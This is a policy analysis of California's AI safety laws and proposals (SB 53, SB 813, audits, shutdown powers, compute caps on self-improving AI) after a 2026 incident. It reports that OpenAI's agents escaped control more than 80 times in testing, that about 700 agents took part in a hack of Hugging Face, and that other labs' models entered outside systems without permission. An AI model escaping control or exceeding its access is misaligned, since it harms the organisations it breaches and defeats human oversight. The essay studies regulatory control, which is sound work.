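OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by sending mostly public material and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI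 had published since the breach.

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control once for each of the two defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 700 agents that Xinhua says took part in the attack, the penalty would be $3.5 million. The penalty could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them, as a court did with Johnson & Johnson's marketing. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation involving a $200 million model, and the court would not have had to decide how to count agents.

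The lawsuit shows that California can still seek court orders without SB 1047. But Attorney General Rob Bonta now has to persuade a judge that general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance also govern the testing of AI models. SB 1047 would have given the court a duty of reasonable care written for AI developers and a list of factors for applying it. Critics called that duty too vague, but the terms "unfair" and "nuisance" give a developer even less guidance on how to build a sandbox for testing models.

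Bonta may have had another basis for acting. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, notes that OpenAI made binding security commitments to his office when it restructured in 2025. Those commitments apply only to OpenAI. Mission Local reports that models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into outside organisations' systems without permission, and that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

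### Was the weaker law worth having?

After the breach, Wiener said that SB 1047's supporters had been right and that those who dismissed the risks it addressed as science fiction had been wrong. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill could have required audits and made companies do more to prevent a loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have put state AI policy about two years ahead.

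Others think California was right to start with less. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as requiring transparency first to build evidence for later rules, without freezing a valuable technology. Newsom's office answered criticism of the veto by saying SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had urged the veto, said they did not regret doing so, though Khanna still wanted federal regulation instead.

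The best argument for SB 53 is that SB 1047 was no longer a realistic option after Newsom vetoed it. An override needs two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where SB 1047 had passed with 48. Wiener therefore had to choose between a bill Newsom would sign and no law. In July 2026, Wiener still told KQED that SB 53 was strong and that he had worked hard to produce a bill Newsom would accept. The lack of a realistic alternative is a good defence of Wiener's compromise but not of the veto, because Newsom could have had the stronger law by signing SB 1047.

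The risk that courts would strike down SB 1047 is a second argument for the redesign, but that risk applied mainly to the assessment of possible harm in the bill's statement of compliance. California could have dropped that assessment and kept the ban on dangerous models, the shutdown duty and the power to seek injunctions.

Events so far give little support to the claim that SB 53 produces evidence. In the first major incident after the law took effect, the state's emergency office concluded that OpenAI was not required to send it a report. The public learned what happened from Hugging Face, from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, and from outside researchers who had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI investigated or fixed its security failures. The figure of 80 incidents came from the Attorney General's investigation. The state may have learned more from OpenAI's confidential summaries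 of internal risk, but nobody outside can check. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The law did give legislators something specific to fix. If they asked an official why a breach of this size fell below the threshold, the official could point to the words responsible. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late August OpenAI itself was asking the state to strengthen the law. Widening a definition in an existing law is easier than passing a new one, though the breach would probably have created pressure for legislation even without a law to amend.

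## Outside verification and standards set by the state

If California widened the definition of a critical safety incident, companies would report more, but they would still write their own safety frameworks and check their own compliance. A state can add outside control in four steps, each stronger than the one before:

1. Voluntary verification: the state approves outside verifiers, and companies may hire them.
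2. Mandatory audits: each company must have an outsider check whether it follows its own plan.
3. Minimum standards: the state decides what every company must do.
4. Power to halt or limit development: a court or an official can stop a company's work or slow it down.

SB 1047 included some form of the last three. By early December 2026, California had enacted only voluntary verification for frontier developers. In late August, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, and Newsom's administration was recommending the other three steps.

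| Law or proposal | What it adds to a company's own framework | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | No outside audit | Enacted |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary verification | Signed in September 2026 |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Yearly audits from 2030 | Dropped in September 2025 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028 | Enacted |
| SB 1047 | Yearly audits, a duty of reasonable care and court orders | Vetoed in September 2024 |
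| Executive Order N-9-26 | A study of onsite verifiers and a "kill switch" | Issued on 18 September 2026 |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | State standards, shutdown orders and limits on self-improving AI | Proposed |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Limits on computing power | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |

### Voluntary verification

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to set the rules for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. Applicants must demonstrate their competence and describe the tests and measurements they propose to use. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

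AB 1405, signed the same month, creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. It covers auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. SB 813 singles out those who can also judge the risks.

SB 813 originally gave the state a larger role. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), written for a July hearing, describes a seven-member commission that would have published two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and one for companies that wanted to show they did much better. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to write standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law dropped the commission and both sets of standards, and the state will instead approve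 verifiers, who will use their own tests.

Two approved verifiers could therefore examine the same model and disagree, and a company could hire whichever it expected to be more lenient. The rule on fees doesn't prevent this, because a verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its client. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage bonds while being paid by the banks that sold them. SB 813 offers some protection by requiring verifiers to report each year on their methods and on changes to their funding, and by requiring the agency to have a procedure for suspending those whose integrity is in doubt.

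The law also specifies that no developer has to hire a verifier. A company might still do so to reassure customers or to prepare for a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 1047 treated its factors for reasonable care similarly. But a company that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to hire a verifier, even though the public would learn the most from an audit of that company.

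SB 813 restores one small part of SB 1047, which also put the Government Operations Agency in charge of regulating auditors. The bill brings back almost none of SB 1047's constitutional risk because it doesn't require developers to say or do anything.

### Mandatory audits

Starting in 2026, SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with all their safety duties. Those duties included reasonable care, so the auditor would have had to judge both whether the company had run the tests it promised and whether a careful company would have run better ones.

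The audit clause in SB 53's July 2025 draft, reprinted in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis from that month, was narrower. From 2030, an auditor would have reported each year on whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. The developer would have had to hand over all the materials the auditor reasonably needed. The auditor would then have sent a summary to the Attorney General, who could have published only anonymised findings.

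The question about clarity could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework ten months before it released the model and called the framework's wording ambiguous. An auditor who read the framework during those months might have noticed the ambiguity and asked what triggered the misalignment safeguards. However, the clause would not have taken effect for another four years.

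Audits also change a company's calculation about whether to keep an expensive promise. The company that could save $300,000 by skipping its ten-day test would do so if it saw only a 1 in 5 chance of a $1 million penalty. Suppose a yearly audit raises that chance to 9 in 10. The expected penalty becomes

0.9 × $1 million = $900,000,

and the company runs the test. But an audit can't deter a breach that saves the company more than the maximum penalty.

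Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework much like California's, and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Akerman reports that the bill passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Auditors can see unredacted documents, so a company can't hide a bad result from them by calling it a trade secret. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and send copies to the state's Attorney General and emergency agency. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

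The Illinois report, which the lead auditor must sign, must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, and the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. This list closely follows the one in SB 1047, but the audits differ in substance because Illinois has no duty of reasonable care. A company that promises two days of biological testing and completes them will pass, even if two days is far too short.

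New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to have a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In July 2025, the Assembly committee told California legislators that the act required independent audits too, but it was citing an early version of the bill. Akerman describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require such audits of frontier developers, and says New York had no clear way to verify compliance. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted their laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

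### Are there enough auditors?

Trade associations have mostly objected that the auditing profession does not exist yet. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked agreed procedures or rules of professional conduct. The Computer and Communications Industry Association warned Illinois that its audits could become "process for process's sake".

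Illinois tells its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has written generally accepted standards for judging questions such as whether a company properly tested its model for bioweapons risks. An auditor can still check whether the tests happened, how long they took and who saw the results.

The objection also supports a law like SB 813, which the Chamber opposed unless amended. The Assembly committee argued in 2025 that a government should help create a market for auditors when companies won't, and chose 2030 as the starting date to give the market time to grow. Few people will train for a profession without customers, so a voluntary scheme may produce good rules for auditors but very few audits. A duty that starts several years later gives auditors a reason to prepare.

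### The constitutional risk in an audit

A requirement to open records to an auditor regulates conduct, as a financial audit requirement does, so it raises few speech problems. Requiring the company to publish the results is riskier. A finding that a company ran six days of tests after promising ten is a factual statement about the company's own past conduct, like the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit allowed in *Sanchez*. But an auditor's view that senior safety staff have too little authority is an opinion, and Illinois requires companies to publish such opinions.

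The pregnancy centres in *NIFLA* won even though their notice plainly described the state's services, so it might not help the state to argue that nobody would mistake the auditor's opinion for the company's. Akerman thinks the disclosures in SB 315 look factual and a challenge would probably fail, but it wrote this in June 2026, five months before *Sanchez*. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 carried less risk because the auditor, who had chosen the job, would have written to the Attorney General, and the company would not have had to publish anything about the audit.

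A company might also argue that "substantially complied" is vague, though Akerman expects such a claim to face an "uphill battle". The company's strongest point would be that Illinois can penalise it for failing to meet audit requirements that refer to standards nobody has written.

### Checking whether the plan is good enough

An outside verifier could also judge a company's plan, which would bring back part of what SB 1047 left to the courts. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued on 18 September 2026, asked the Government Operations Agency to study four changes to state law by mid-November:

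- putting verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having verifiers check companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing it regularly
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include recent losses of control.

The order also moved SB 813's deadline forward to 1 May 2027 and set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the first tasks under AB 1405. The order itself doesn't require anything of AI companies.

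An onsite verifier could watch a company use a new model internally for months before release. SB 53 covers that period only with confidential summaries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants for similar reasons. Those inspectors work for the government, and they move between plants so that they don't grow too close to the staff. A private verifier that spends years in one laboratory, and is paid by that laboratory, would need similar safeguards for its independence.

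Under the order's proposal for checking frameworks, a verifier would decide which standards were adequate. That would help with a technology that changes quickly, but it raises a different constitutional problem. California courts let the legislature leave technical details to others only if it sets the basic policy itself and provides safeguards against abuse. A law that required every framework to satisfy a private firm, without specifying what the firm should look for, could fail that test.

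Two other proposals from June 2026 would have outsiders judge quality. A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would make large developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year to check their compliance and the adequacy of their frameworks. Anthropic proposed that an independent evaluator read each developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. The evaluator would give its own opinion in its own name, which would avoid compelling the company to speak.

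In 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure. But by June 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to "go beyond transparency" and regulate frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory tests and a power to block unsafe releases.

### Minimum standards set by the state

On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations that the Government Operations Agency had prepared with the emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. The recommendations, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), call for the state, "not companies themselves", to set baseline standards for all AI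 companies. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release.

This would reverse the central choice in SB 53 by restoring a standard of conduct set outside the company, as in SB 1047, though possibly a much more detailed one. SB 1047 required reasonable care and left a court to decide afterwards what that meant. A baseline could require at least ten working days of outside testing for biological risks before every release, so a company couldn't comply by promising two.

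Such a rule would be easy to understand, so courts would be unlikely to strike it down as vague. But it may set the wrong period, since ten days may be too long for a minor update and too short for a model that can run a laboratory. A rule requiring "adequate" testing would be more flexible, but companies would again complain that nobody knows what adequate means, and judges would have less legal history to guide them than they have for "reasonable care." Official guidance could reduce this problem. The Chamber has asked for formal rulemaking, with public comment and court review, whenever state standards are meant to influence companies.

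AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument was strong in 2025, when the governor's working group found no agreed standards for evaluators, but it weakens as companies publish their methods and outsiders test them. SB 813's working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from rival companies, could develop some of the missing standards, but the law doesn't guarantee that they will agree on any.

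A rule requiring a secure test environment would also raise few free speech problems, unless the state made every company publish an explanation of why its environment was secure.

### Power to halt or limit development

The November recommendations would also have companies develop verified plans for shutting down their models, and would let state officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency without first going to court. SB 1047 required companies to be able to shut down their models, but the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge to order a shutdown.

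The Constitution permits the state to act before holding a hearing in some emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that city inspectors could seize poultry they believed was rotten without first giving the owner a hearing, because rotten food is dangerous and the owner could sue afterwards. A California shutdown law would be legally safest if it defined an emergency and guaranteed a prompt hearing. Food inspectors can examine poultry themselves, but officials might have to rely on a developer's information to decide within hours whether its model was out of control. The power would also be useless if officials learned of the danger too late, as they would have with the attack on Hugging Face, so it depends on faster and wider incident reporting.

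Newsom's recommendations go beyond SB 1047 by proposing a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. On 7 December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill on the subject, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors.

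Under the bill, large developers would publish monthly reports, checked by outsiders, on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used to build more capable systems, delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, or require that a minimum share of computing power go to reducing risk. Before doing any of these, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

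Focal News describes the cap as a limit on the *share* of computing power that goes to self-improvement. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and uses 45,000 for this work. A cap of 40 per cent would cut that to 40,000. But if the laboratory bought another 100,000 chips, it could use 80,000, almost twice as many as before the cap. This kind of cap therefore slows a company that can't get more chips much more than one that can, unless the office keeps lowering the cap.

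Companies would also dispute how to classify their work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and a company near its cap would have a strong incentive to call that work risk reduction. Clear definitions would matter both for enforcing the cap and for giving companies fair notice of what it covers. The reports should be easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge than SB 53's risk assessments, because they mostly consist of numbers about the company's own operations. But the more a company has to judge what counts as "reducing risk", the less the comparison with emissions reports helps the state.

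A ban on releasing a model might restrict speech, particularly if the developer wanted to publish the weights, while a cap on chips doesn't obviously do so. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that a licensing rule for exporting encryption code unlawfully restricted speech in advance, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A developer could make a similar argument about weights, and could have made it against SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases.

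Caps raise another constitutional question because many of the chips are outside California. States may not excessively burden interstate trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although farmers raised most of the pigs elsewhere. Akerman relies on that case to defend Illinois's audits. The case would offer less support for a California cap on research in a Tennessee data centre, because the pork law applied only to meat sold in California.

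Becker's bill was part of a larger package. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package would also create safety standards, require emergency shutdown plans and put a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium would be the strongest control on the scale, and SB 1047 contained no similar measure.

The federal government may try to block such laws. A December 2025 federal executive order told agencies to work towards displacing state AI rules, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* describes Bonta's opposition to another attempt. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will decide whether to keep the deadlines in Newsom's executive order and whether to sign any of the new bills.
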